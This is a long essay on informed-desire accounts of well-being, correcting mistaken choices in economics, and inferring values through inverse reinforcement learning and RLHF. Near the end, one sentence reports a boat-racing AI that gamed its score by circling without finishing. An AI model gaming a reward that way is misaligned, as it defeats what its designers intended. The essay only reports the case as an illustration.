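Like Dewey, Brandt holds that knowing the consequences can change a want. But Dewey's inquirer reaches a judgment, while Brandt's patient goes through a causal process, and whatever wants she has at the end pass the test. A want may survive only because it is hard to change, like a fear acquired in early childhood. Brandt accepted this result because he thought facts and logic had influenced such a want as much as they could. Vivid thoughts can also destroy a harmless want. A man who pictured his digestion at every mouthful might lose his appetite.

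### Railton and Lonnie

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, acknowledged a debt to Brandt but replaced Brandt's therapy with an imaginary adviser. He thought that naturalistic accounts of how norms arise tend to lose their moral force, while those that offer a basis for moral criticism, including Dewey's, tend to lose their firm connection with psychology.

Railton compares wanting a thing with tasting it. Someone finds sugar sweet if they are made so that sugar ordinarily produces a certain sensation in them, and wants something if they are made so that it ordinarily attracts them. Both responses depend on a set of facts about the person, the thing and the surroundings, which Railton calls the reduction basis. Because a want may reflect ignorance or confusion, he imagines giving any person, A, full knowledge of himself, his circumstances and the laws of nature, along with unlimited imagination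 and faultless reasoning about means. He calls the result A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual condition. On this account, whatever would satisfy those wants is good for A.

The question is roundabout because A and A+ differ. A+ knows everything, so he needs no more information, but he might well want A to seek some.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable, has an upset stomach and craves the familiar taste of milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often fail to notice. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. The informed Lonnie, "Lonnie-Plus", knows this, as well as how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and what would happen if he went without them. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids, or at least to drink them. They are good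 for Lonnie, although he desires milk.

Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts in the reduction basis, not because Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, wants them for him. These facts include Lonnie's dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new tastes, and the effects of the drinks he can get. Railton compares a person who knows all the relevant physics and puts the probability of a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample at one fifth. The physical facts explain the estimate, not the reverse. This makes Railton harder to class with those who say that things are good because an informed person would want them. But the comparison is imperfect. The uranium's rate of decay does not depend on what an informed person would think, whereas Lonnie's dehydration bears on his good, and his shoe size does not, only because Lonnie-Plus would take the first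 into account and ignore the second.

Railton wants facts about a person's good to explain things. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did. Perry might have objected that water explains the recovery and value adds nothing to the explanation. Railton answers that chemists still explain reactions by valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, even though physicists can explain valence by atomic structure.

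He also thinks that interests shape wants over time. Suppose Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a 7-Up sign, buys two bottles, and drinks several more that night. The next morning he feels much better. After getting sick on a few more trips, he comes to want clear liquids when he is ill and to avoid milk, although he may never learn why. Railton admits that this mechanism is unreliable. Many people never recognise some of their most fundamental interests, and a culture can teach its members wants that are bad for them.

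White would have recognised the structure of Railton's account, which explains "desirable" as "desired under suitable conditions" and compares desire with a sense. Railton claims less for the result than Dewey did. He says that someone who doubts a want, and becomes vividly convinced that her informed self would not support it, will presumably feel this as a reason against acting on it. He allows that the adjustment may be "merely psychological" and not required by logic. White's argument does not refute this modest link between value and motive, because Railton does not derive a duty from it.

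### Can one person judge very different lives?

Lonnie-Plus has an easy task because he is comparing drinks. But Railton's account also covers careers and ways of life, and Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable for these choices.

To compare two lives, an adviser has to know what each is like to live, and a description may tell her little about that, just as a description of pineapple tells her little about its taste. Suppose she lives both lives, first as a surgeon in a city and then as a nun in a remote convent. She arrives at the convent with a surgeon's memories, so she does not learn what convent life is like for a woman who has known nothing else. If she instead forgets each life before she begins the next, and recovers all her memories at the end, she must judge the nun's contentment with memories the nun lacked, and that contentment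 may have depended on lacking them. Sobel argues more generally, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) doubted that the idea of a fully informed "Ideal Advisor" is coherent. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates the argument with a choice of ice cream. Choosing liquorice over peach does not give a person tastes that she would otherwise have lacked. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" means choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normally, each life can be fully appreciated only by a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

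Rosati also argued that if there could be such an adviser, the actual person might have no reason to listen to her. For example, a woman who lacks empathy may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser must feel for the friends to know how much this hurts them, but the woman may be unmoved by what an empathetic adviser wants, much as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raised the similar worry that a fully informed counterpart would be so different from the person that it is hard to see how the counterpart's motives, even those concerning that person, could matter to that person's good.

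### Replies

The chocolate example does not count against Railton's view, because he does not ask what A+ wants for himself. A sensible adviser would take the dislike of chocolate into account, as Lonnie-Plus does with Lonnie's distaste for clear liquids. The case of the tactless woman is harder. If she wants to keep her friends, her adviser can tell her that she is losing them, which gives her a reason she can recognise. If she does not care whether she keeps them, the adviser may still want her to be kinder for the friends' sake. But this wish concerns the friends' good, and Railton can deny that it shows anything about her own.

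Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, her adviser should give that wish weight. The reply does not help with a woman who is content to be obtuse.

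Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, brings the adviser closer to the person in a different way. My informed self cannot reasonably want me to want something if wanting it would be irrational for me, or if I have no rational way of acquiring the desire. So what the adviser can want for me depends on what it could reliably convey to me. This makes the advice easier to accept, but a truth about my good that I could never be brought to understand no longer counts towards what my adviser should want for me.

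Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, but not to a theory that requires her to know only what she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself speaks of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Norlin adds that Rosati shows only that the idea of an Ideal Advisor leads to vexing problems, not that such a being is impossible.

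Fumagalli (2025) defends this retreat from full information in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He calls the version that requires complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities "untenable" and argues for a less demanding one, which counts the preferences that people can form from accurate information and considered judgment. In his view, being informed is a matter of degree, and how much information a person needs may depend on who she is and what she is choosing. Nobody then has to hold the experience of two whole lives in one mind, but someone has to decide how much information is enough. For Lonnie's choice of drink, it is enough to know that he is dehydrated and what milk does. For the choice between surgery and the convent, it isn't clear what would be enough, and Fumagalli reports the critics' complaint that any answer depends on evaluative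 assumptions. If the critics are right, this version is easier to use than Railton's but cannot define a person's good in purely factual terms.

Zhuang (2025) raises another objection to Railton's version in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asking what makes something good for a person in itself rather than as a means to something else, such as health. In the paper's example, David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his flat, and his informed self would want him to go. Zhuang considers three explanations and finds a problem with each. If only the informed David could know that music is good for him, the account seems to depend on David's own opinion and risks circularity. If we know it because he already loves music, his good depends on his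 present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we know it because he would come to love music once informed, this seems to give the actual David, who may feel nothing for music, no reason to go.

Railton can reject the last step, because Lonnie does not care for clear liquids either, and they still do him good. If David would enjoy the festival once he got there, that is a fact about the actual David, just as it is a fact about Sobel's pineapple-lover that he would like pineapple. The first step is mistaken because what makes something good for David is different from how an onlooker could find it out. Zhuang anticipates this answer and replies that the account still rests on an unexplained personal desire. That is true, but Railton can look for the explanation in David's constitution, just as he would look there to explain a taste for sugar.

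### Why correct a desire at all?

In 2005 the moral philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should care whether those desires are informed. He compared desires to a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, any reading would be right and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch argued that correcting desires likewise makes sense if they track an existing value, but looks arbitrary if they create it.

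By 2009 Sobel, who had attacked full information accounts fifteen years earlier, was defending the practice of correcting desires. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers cleanse her palate between flavours and change the order, so that toothpaste does not spoil the first one. They want her to respond to what each flavour is really like, and they need not believe that any flavour is best apart from her liking it. Information, he says, likewise makes a desire a response to the actual option instead of a mistaken picture of it. Enoch was not satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's answer seems right for flavours, where the person who tastes the ice cream is also the person who will eat it, but it is less clear that it works for lives, because living a life changes the person who has to judge it.

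Dewey can give Enoch a simpler reason to correct a desire. Dewey thought a judgment of worth is a prediction, and if so, information improves it. Later events show whether the prediction was right, so the person's present informed desire does not make it right. Dewey also does not need values that exist independently of human beings, because the prediction is partly about how the person and others will respond.

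### Dewey's person is also under appraisal

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson judges that informed-desire theories are the closest of current theories of the good to Dewey's. Dewey also tied the good to desires that people approve on reflection, but Anderson finds that his aims differ from those of most recent theorists.

Full-information theories usually accept a person's character as it is, improve only her knowledge and reasoning, and identify her good with what she would then want. Dewey held that before endorsing a want we must ask whether we, or an impartial observer, could approve of someone who had it. In Anderson's summary, the good is what good people desire, meaning people with foresight and wide sympathies. The contrast is clearest in the case of a spiteful man. Railton accepts that some people may be constituted so that unattractive things are essential to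 their flourishing. On his view, if the spiteful man's informed self would still want him to have his revenge, then revenge is good for him, and we should say that it is morally bad. Dewey would have the man first ask whether he can approve of being someone who enjoys revenge.

A critic can object that Dewey confuses what is good for a person with what a good person desires. Bad people sometimes benefit from being bad, and Railton's separation of the two questions lets us say so. The phrase "what good people desire" also looks circular, but this objection is weaker, because foresight and sympathy can be described without first saying what is good, and Dewey was not offering a definition. Dewey's best answer to the first, more serious objection is the one he gave the hedonists, that a person's choices help to shape his character. This gives the spiteful man good reason to examine his wants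 while he can still change them, but an onlooker can still say that, as he is, he enjoys his revenge and loses nothing by it.

Anderson also says that Dewey refused to turn a method of inquiry into a fixed standard. Information is never complete, because circumstances change and people imagine new ways to live. Fully informed people would not want to learn anything more, yet learning is part of what makes a human life good. She calls the wish to skip to the end and see what is ultimately valuable "a desire to skip human life". Railton can answer part of this, since A+ can want A to go on learning. He also ties a person's good to the facts that hold at a given time, so it can change as they do. But he cannot accept Dewey's view that the possibilities are themselves unfinished.

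For Dewey, what a person approves on reflection is evidence of what is good, and further inquiry may overturn it. Railton would say the same of any actual person's reflection, because no actual person is A+, the fully informed version of themselves. But Railton takes the approval as evidence of what that perfectly informed self would want, while Dewey takes it only as evidence of how later experience and criticism will go.

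### Lonnie on both accounts

On Dewey's account, Lonnie would appraise the milk much as the woman with the stomach aches appraised her ice cream. He might learn from a pharmacist that he is dehydrated and choose water instead. Railton and Dewey agree that Lonnie desires the milk but that it is not desirable. Both base this judgment on the same facts about his body, and neither gives his craving any weight.

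Railton and Dewey disagree about what is good for Lonnie before anyone has inquired. Railton says that clear liquids are already good for him while he is asking for milk. Dewey held in 1915 that a thing has no determinate value for a person's choice until he has judged it. Railton is closer to what people ordinarily say, that Lonnie did not know what was good for him. Dewey can reply that water would have helped Lonnie all along, and that this is a fact about water and bodies which Lonnie needs for his judgment. In a case as simple as thirst, it matters little which description one prefers.

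The 7-Up example matters more. On Railton's account, Lonnie's wants have come to fit his interests, even if he has no idea why, while on Dewey's he has acquired a useful habit but has not appraised anything. Suppose that on a later trip he is thirsty and listless because he has developed diabetes. Out of habit he buys more sugary soda, which makes him worse. If he had understood that the drinks helped by replacing lost water, he would at least have had a reason to ask whether the cause was the same this time. Railton would not be surprised, since he says that such learning guarantees neither accuracy nor understanding.

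The accounts differ most when Lonnie asks whether to go home. Suppose that if he stays a year he will come to like being a stranger in new places, and that if he leaves he will settle happily among people he has always known. Lonnie-Plus must now compare two lives that would make Lonnie into two different men, and Sobel's and Rosati's objections apply to this comparison. On Dewey's account, Lonnie needs no such adviser, because he can stay another month, notice which wants are growing in him, and ask whether he is glad to have them.

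But the month will change Lonnie too, so if he approves of staying at the end of it, that will be partly because he stayed. Dewey therefore faces Rosati's difficulty on a smaller scale. He can reply that Lonnie should also listen to people who stayed and people who left, and can reconsider next year. This is sensible advice for reversible choices, but it helps less when someone is deciding whether to have a child, since no short trial resembles having one and nobody can undo it.

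The pharmacist could correct Lonnie's craving for milk without knowing anything about his character, because nearly everyone in his condition needs water and wants to feel better. She has no comparable basis for judging whether he should go home.

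## Economists remove mistakes from observed choices

The pharmacist could talk to Lonnie before she advised him, but an economist judging whether a tax or a new railway will leave people better off usually has to work from records of what they bought. Paul Samuelson, an American economist, provided a theory for this practice in 1938, when he proposed to explain demand from choices alone, without any claim about how much satisfaction goods bring. His central rule was that a shopper who buys A when she could have afforded B will not, at other prices, buy B when she could have afforded A. If her purchases obey this rule, or a stronger version that covers longer chains of purchases, an economist can describe them as following a single stable ranking, known as revealed preference.

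The café owner's receipts, twenty-nine for coffee and one for tea, break the rule if the woman could have afforded either drink every time, because no ranking that puts one drink above the other fits all thirty. The owner could explain the tea as a slip, a cold or a change of mind, but nothing in the receipts favors one explanation over another.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi saw two advantages in working from choices. Economists could drop an outdated psychology in which people pursue only pleasure, and they could study behaviour that anyone can observe instead of feelings known only by introspection. But choices are useful only if they show what people really prefer, and Harsanyi thought that sometimes they do not. In 1977 he distinguished manifest preferences, which appear in a person's behaviour, from the true preferences she would have if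 she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. In the later paper he called them actual and informed preferences.

In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he wrongly thinks it better than A, though B will not work against his type of the disease. Harsanyi says that Ron's informed preference is for A, much as Railton says that clear liquids are good for Lonnie. Addiction is less simple, because an addict may decide on reflection that he would be better off without the drug and then give in whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi accepts the considered decision as the real preference if the addict seems serious about it, for example because he seeks medical help. He gives the same weight to a dying patient's decision to keep taking painkillers, and to Freud's decision to refuse strong ones in his last illness because he wanted to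 think clearly.

Harsanyi admits that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly. Economists had turned to choices partly to avoid relying on such constructs. The lack of direct observation hardly matters in Ron's case, because he wants to recover and a doctor knows which medicine works. But a doctor can't determine from medical knowledge how much pain a clear head is worth to a dying patient.

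### Choices recorded with their circumstances

An economist can keep a fuller record of choices instead of trying to infer what lies behind them. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, final version 2009) describes each choice situation by a pair (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the way a menu presents the options, the prominence of a default, and the time of the decision.

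They use these records to define a ranking. Roughly, x is "unambiguously chosen" over y, written x P* y, if the person never picks y when x is available, in any admitted circumstance. If her choices between x and y reverse, the planner cannot rank them and must "live with whatever ambiguity remains". Bernheim and Rangel think choices can guide a planner "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else", so they do not suppose that P* expresses a hidden preference.

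An analyst first has to decide which features belong to the options and which to the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the car. They also include hunger in the description of the options, because it affects what food is worth to a person. By the same reasoning, the woman's one choice of tea does not contradict her choices of coffee if she had a cold that evening. But if an analyst wrote every detail of the situation into the options, no option would ever appear in two choices, and past choices would give no guidance.

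### Cake or fruit

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made a cafeteria the standard case. Customers tend to take whatever is in the most prominent place on the counter, and the director has to put something there. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reduce the case to one customer, Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is in front. He would pay a little extra for the one in front, so the director cannot say that he is indifferent.

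To see how Bernheim and Rangel's ranking treats Joe, it helps to add yoghurt to the counter. The choices that involve yoghurt are invented.

| Options on the counter | In front | Joe takes |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, fruit | Cake | Cake |
| Cake, fruit | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake, yoghurt | Either | Yoghurt |
| Fruit, yoghurt | Either | Fruit |
| Cake, fruit, yoghurt | Any | Fruit |

Joe never takes yoghurt when he could have fruit, so fruit P* yoghurt. He never takes cake when he could have yoghurt, so yoghurt P* cake. But he once took cake when he could have had fruit, so fruit P* cake does not hold, which shows that P* need not be transitive.

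The ranking can never run in a circle, though, which makes it usable. Suppose that cake also ranked above fruit, and that all three were on the counter. Joe could not take the fruit, because cake is available, nor the cake, because yoghurt is available, nor the yoghurt, because fruit is available. But he takes something, so the circle is impossible. This assumes only that the situations admitted include a choice from every finite set of options, and that the person always picks something. On any counter, therefore, at least one item has nothing ranked above it.

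When cake and fruit are the only options, neither ranks above the other, so the criterion doesn't help the director decide which to put in front. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) notes that the criterion can leave such gaps because its requirement is so strong. In other cases the gaps are narrower. Infante and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Those who were first given the mug and could then sell it valued it at $7.12. Suppose one person gave both figures, depending on the question. The mug would rank above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12, but it would have no ranking against the sums in between.

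An economist can reduce the gaps by counting choices from fewer circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want a rigorous justification for each exclusion. They have suggested excluding "suspect" choices, which Infante and colleagues explain as those made in conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a plan. Some economists who study taxes similarly trust the choices people make when the displayed price includes the tax. This is easy to defend because people have to pay the tax whether or not they notice it.

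Joe's case is harder. Whatever is at the front of the counter attracts his attention, so any doubt about his choice of cake applies equally to his choice of fruit. If the director excludes both, she has no evidence left. Suppose Joe also orders lunch on a form a day ahead, and he ticks fruit. If she counts only the form, fruit ranks above cake. But Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choices made at different times, and find reasons on both sides. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is safer from lapses of self-control. Others trust the later one because they think a person properly appreciates a reward only in the moment. The director cannot settle this from the choices alone, so she has to decide on other grounds which of them to believe.

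### A rational self inside Joe

Sunstein and Thaler want the director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. They call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The director should therefore work out what Joe would take under those conditions. Infante and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, call this method preference purification. The analyst treats an observed choice as a true preference plus errors, and removes the errors.

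To test the idea, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, a man with Joe's feelings but Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settle which is better, he will take that one wherever it is placed. But he still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and they know of no argument that there must be a single correct way to do so. If there isn't one, SuperReasoner has no preference between the two. He still feels drawn to whichever is in front, and he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking it. A man without any of Joe's limits may therefore behave exactly as Joe does.

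A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must rank all the options. SuperReasoner could then construct a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, but the director could not have found it among Joe's preferences, because it would be SuperReasoner's own.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an inner rational agent, a self with complete and settled preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. They find no basis for this self in psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. It does not help to identify the inner self with "System 2", the slow, reflective processes that a well-known account of the mind contrasts with fast, automatic ones. The reflective processes evolved later, and Kahneman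 describes them as coming in when the automatic ones run into difficulty. This gives no reason to expect that they contain a complete ranking of preferences of their own.

The objection does not apply to every correction. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product under such complicated tariffs that customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because the order of the tariffs from cheapest to most expensive does not depend on what the customer believes.

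The objection is more serious for a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about risky treatments, but they conflict with expected utility theory, which values a gamble by multiplying the worth of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. The doctor fits a model of how people actually choose, in which they distort probabilities and give losses extra weight, and then removes both effects. Infante and colleagues object that someone who has just read that a risk is 1 per cent believes it is 1 per cent, so there is no false belief to correct. Bleichrodt and his co-authors concede that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and defend the method as the best they can think of when someone must decide from poor data.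 Infante and colleagues accept the method if the doctor uses it only to put the answers into a form that her model can handle, without claiming to have found what the patient really wanted.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. Hausman replied to the criticism, and in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. In his 2012 book he denies that satisfying a preference is what makes a person better off. He treats a preference as her overall judgment of which option is better, which economists can use as evidence of her well-being when it is self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Removing distortions is then like discarding readings from a damaged instrument. This more modest aim needs no inner agent, but it does need an idea of well-being that doesn't depend on preferences.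 Hausman also accepts that sound reasoning may leave some options unranked, so his account may not give the director an answer about Joe.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which roughly concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that the guiding idea of purification can rest on structural rationality and so avoid the inner agent. On this account, an analyst can apply consistency as a standard to Joe's preferences, and no process inside him needs to have met it. This is a good answer to the complaint about psychology. But "always cake" and "always fruit" are equally consistent, so the director cannot use the standard to decide which to put in front.

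### Showing people their own conflicts

Another way to identify mistaken choices is to show people that their choices conflict and let them decide which to change. The American statistician Leonard Savage tried this on himself in 1954 with four gambles devised by the French economist Maurice Allais, picturing each as a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
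|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | Nothing | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. But tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize in gambles 1 and 2, and the same prize in gambles 3 and 4, so he reasoned that they should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4, so he ought to choose either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. He decided that he would not exchange a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had corrected an error.

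Infante and colleagues answer that nothing makes Savage's revision the only correct one. His two choices were inconsistent under his principle, but the principle did not determine which one to change. He decided by trusting his reaction to a further question. Someone more confident that he preferred gamble 4 could have switched from gamble 1 to gamble 2 and been just as consistent.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a similar experiment with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Six were standard rules of rational choice. Under one, a person who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Under another, Savage's principle, a part that two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. For each rule, participants decided whether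 to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves, and their payment could depend on this decision. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as one that picks C over A in the first example, so that Nielsen and Rehbeck could detect people who would agree to anything. Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time.

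They then answered 33 lottery questions that Nielsen and Rehbeck had chosen to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. Finally, the participants saw each conflict on a screen, with the rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

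| Rule | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Removing an option you did not pick changes nothing | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| A over B and B over C means A over C | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Changing a part that both lotteries share changes nothing | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
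| Mixing both lotteries with a third changes nothing | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| The six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, participants did both or made changes that still broke the rule. When they settled a conflict by giving up either the rule or their choices, they kept the standard rule and changed their choices 79 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of these choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The 47 per cent is not an estimate of how often people's choices are mistaken, because the questions were meant to trip people up and the rate varied greatly between rules.

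Some participants may have revised their choices because they wanted to follow any rule they were given. This cannot explain all the revisions, because among people who had accepted both a rule and its opposite, 40 per cent of conflicts with the standard rules led to changed choices, compared with 19 per cent of conflicts with the opposites. But Nielsen and Rehbeck did not let participants revise choices that already fitted a rule, so nobody knows how many of those they would have changed anyway.

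An online version with 500 people gives more reason for caution. It tested only the rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices to fit that rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31 per cent. They also took a test of questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the standard rule more often than they dropped it (36 against 17 per cent), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27 against 30 per cent). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these correlations are hard to interpret. Still, if careful thought led people to change their choices, we would expect the better scorers to do so more often.

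The experiment shows that people sometimes disown choices when they see that those choices break a rule they accept. It is much weaker evidence about reflection in general. The participants considered whether their choices fitted together, which usually leaves open which choice should change, as in Savage's case. Unlike the woman who traced her stomach aches to ice cream, they did not learn what any option would lead to. The stakes were small, and participants left more conflicts alone towards the end, perhaps because they were tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck do not claim that breaking these rules is always a mistake. They also report that when Slovic and Tversky explained such violations to people in 1974, few revised their choices.

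Varaine later reproduced and replicated the study, focusing on differences between the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether such violations are mistakes. It contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which introduces rules in the abstract, with a more direct one advocated by Humphrey and Kruse. It also considers that some people may regard their violations as rational and persist in them deliberately, in which case expected utility theory may be the wrong standard.

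### Whether the preference was already there

Calling a choice a mistake requires a standard to judge it by. In the cases of Ron's medicine and the energy tariffs, the standard is easy to find, because Ron already wants to get well and the customer already wants to pay less. Dewey can accept these corrections, since he thought that people take some ends for granted whenever they judge a means. But he would deny that Joe must have a settled preference between cake and fruit that the director could discover. SuperReasoner at the counter is like Dewey's man with the lobster, who knows all the effects of eating it and still has to decide how much each should count. Infante and colleagues need to claim only that there may be no ranking to find, while Dewey makes the stronger claim that a person who really has to deliberate does not have one yet.

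Nielsen and Rehbeck's results fit either view. A participant who switches lotteries may have discovered a preference she already had, or she may have formed it during the experiment. Repeated revision could provide some evidence of which happened. If people's final choices depended on the order of the questions, there would probably have been no settled preference to discover. If the order made no difference, that would favour an existing preference, though people who form their preferences from the same facts may also make the same choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest studying whether revisions converge over several rounds, as Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball did in 2019 with decisions about retirement saving.

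The cafeteria director could ask Joe to eat fruit for a month and cake for a month, and then to say which he prefers. On Dewey's account, Joe's answer would be better evidence than his earlier choices at the counter, but her trial would have helped to form the preference he reported.

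## Inferring what people value from what they do

The cafeteria director can ask Joe which lunch he prefers, but a program that recommends lunches to thousands of people may have only a record of what they took. Researchers in value learning try to build AI systems that infer what people value, usually from their behaviour or feedback, so that nobody has to specify it in advance.

It is difficult to spell out what people value. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to maximize the total. Unlike a win at chess, most of what people want is not easy to score. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a system trained on a boat-racing game that earned a high score by going in circles and never finished the race.

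In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by starting from behaviour and looking for a reward function that would make it the best thing to do. Such a function could help a system learn a skill from an expert, or help a scientist work out what an animal is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why one might want the reward function and not just a copy of the behaviour. A copy cannot outdo the expert, and it may fail in new surroundings. For example, a system that has only copied how a driver steers cannot handle a new road, but one that has the driver's goal of a quick journey without collisions can plan its own route.

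Like Samuelson's theory of revealed preference, the method starts from observed choices. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every outcome zero fits any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and proposed choosing the function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. Used alone, this rule exaggerates the strength of preferences. If a man takes soup rather than a sandwich and rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the rule gives the soup 1 and the sandwich 0, however little he cared which he had.

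### Choices with noise

Later methods allow for people who do not always choose the same thing. They assume that the probability of an option rises with its reward, in proportion to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is a number that expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is zero, every option is equally likely. If β is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. For two options A and B, the formula becomes

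P(A over B) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))).

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses both versions, the general one for demonstrations of a task and the pairwise one, known as the Bradley–Terry model, for comparisons. Developers use the pairwise version to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The developers then fit a reward function, usually a second model, so that its scores make those picks probable under the formula, and train the language model to earn high scores. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the people comparing answers.

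### Three accounts of one lunch

Suppose an office worker chooses between a doughnut and a salad every day and takes the doughnut 73 per cent of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. So β times the difference in reward between the doughnut and the salad is about 1. To find the difference itself, one has to decide what β is and whether anything besides reward draws him to the doughnut.

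| Account of the worker | β | Temptation added to the doughnut | Doughnut's reward minus salad's | Predicted share of doughnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He likes the doughnut better and chooses with some noise | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| He tends to take whatever is worse | −1 | 0 | −1 | 73% |
| He values the salad more but the doughnut tempts him | 1 | 2 | −1 | 73% |

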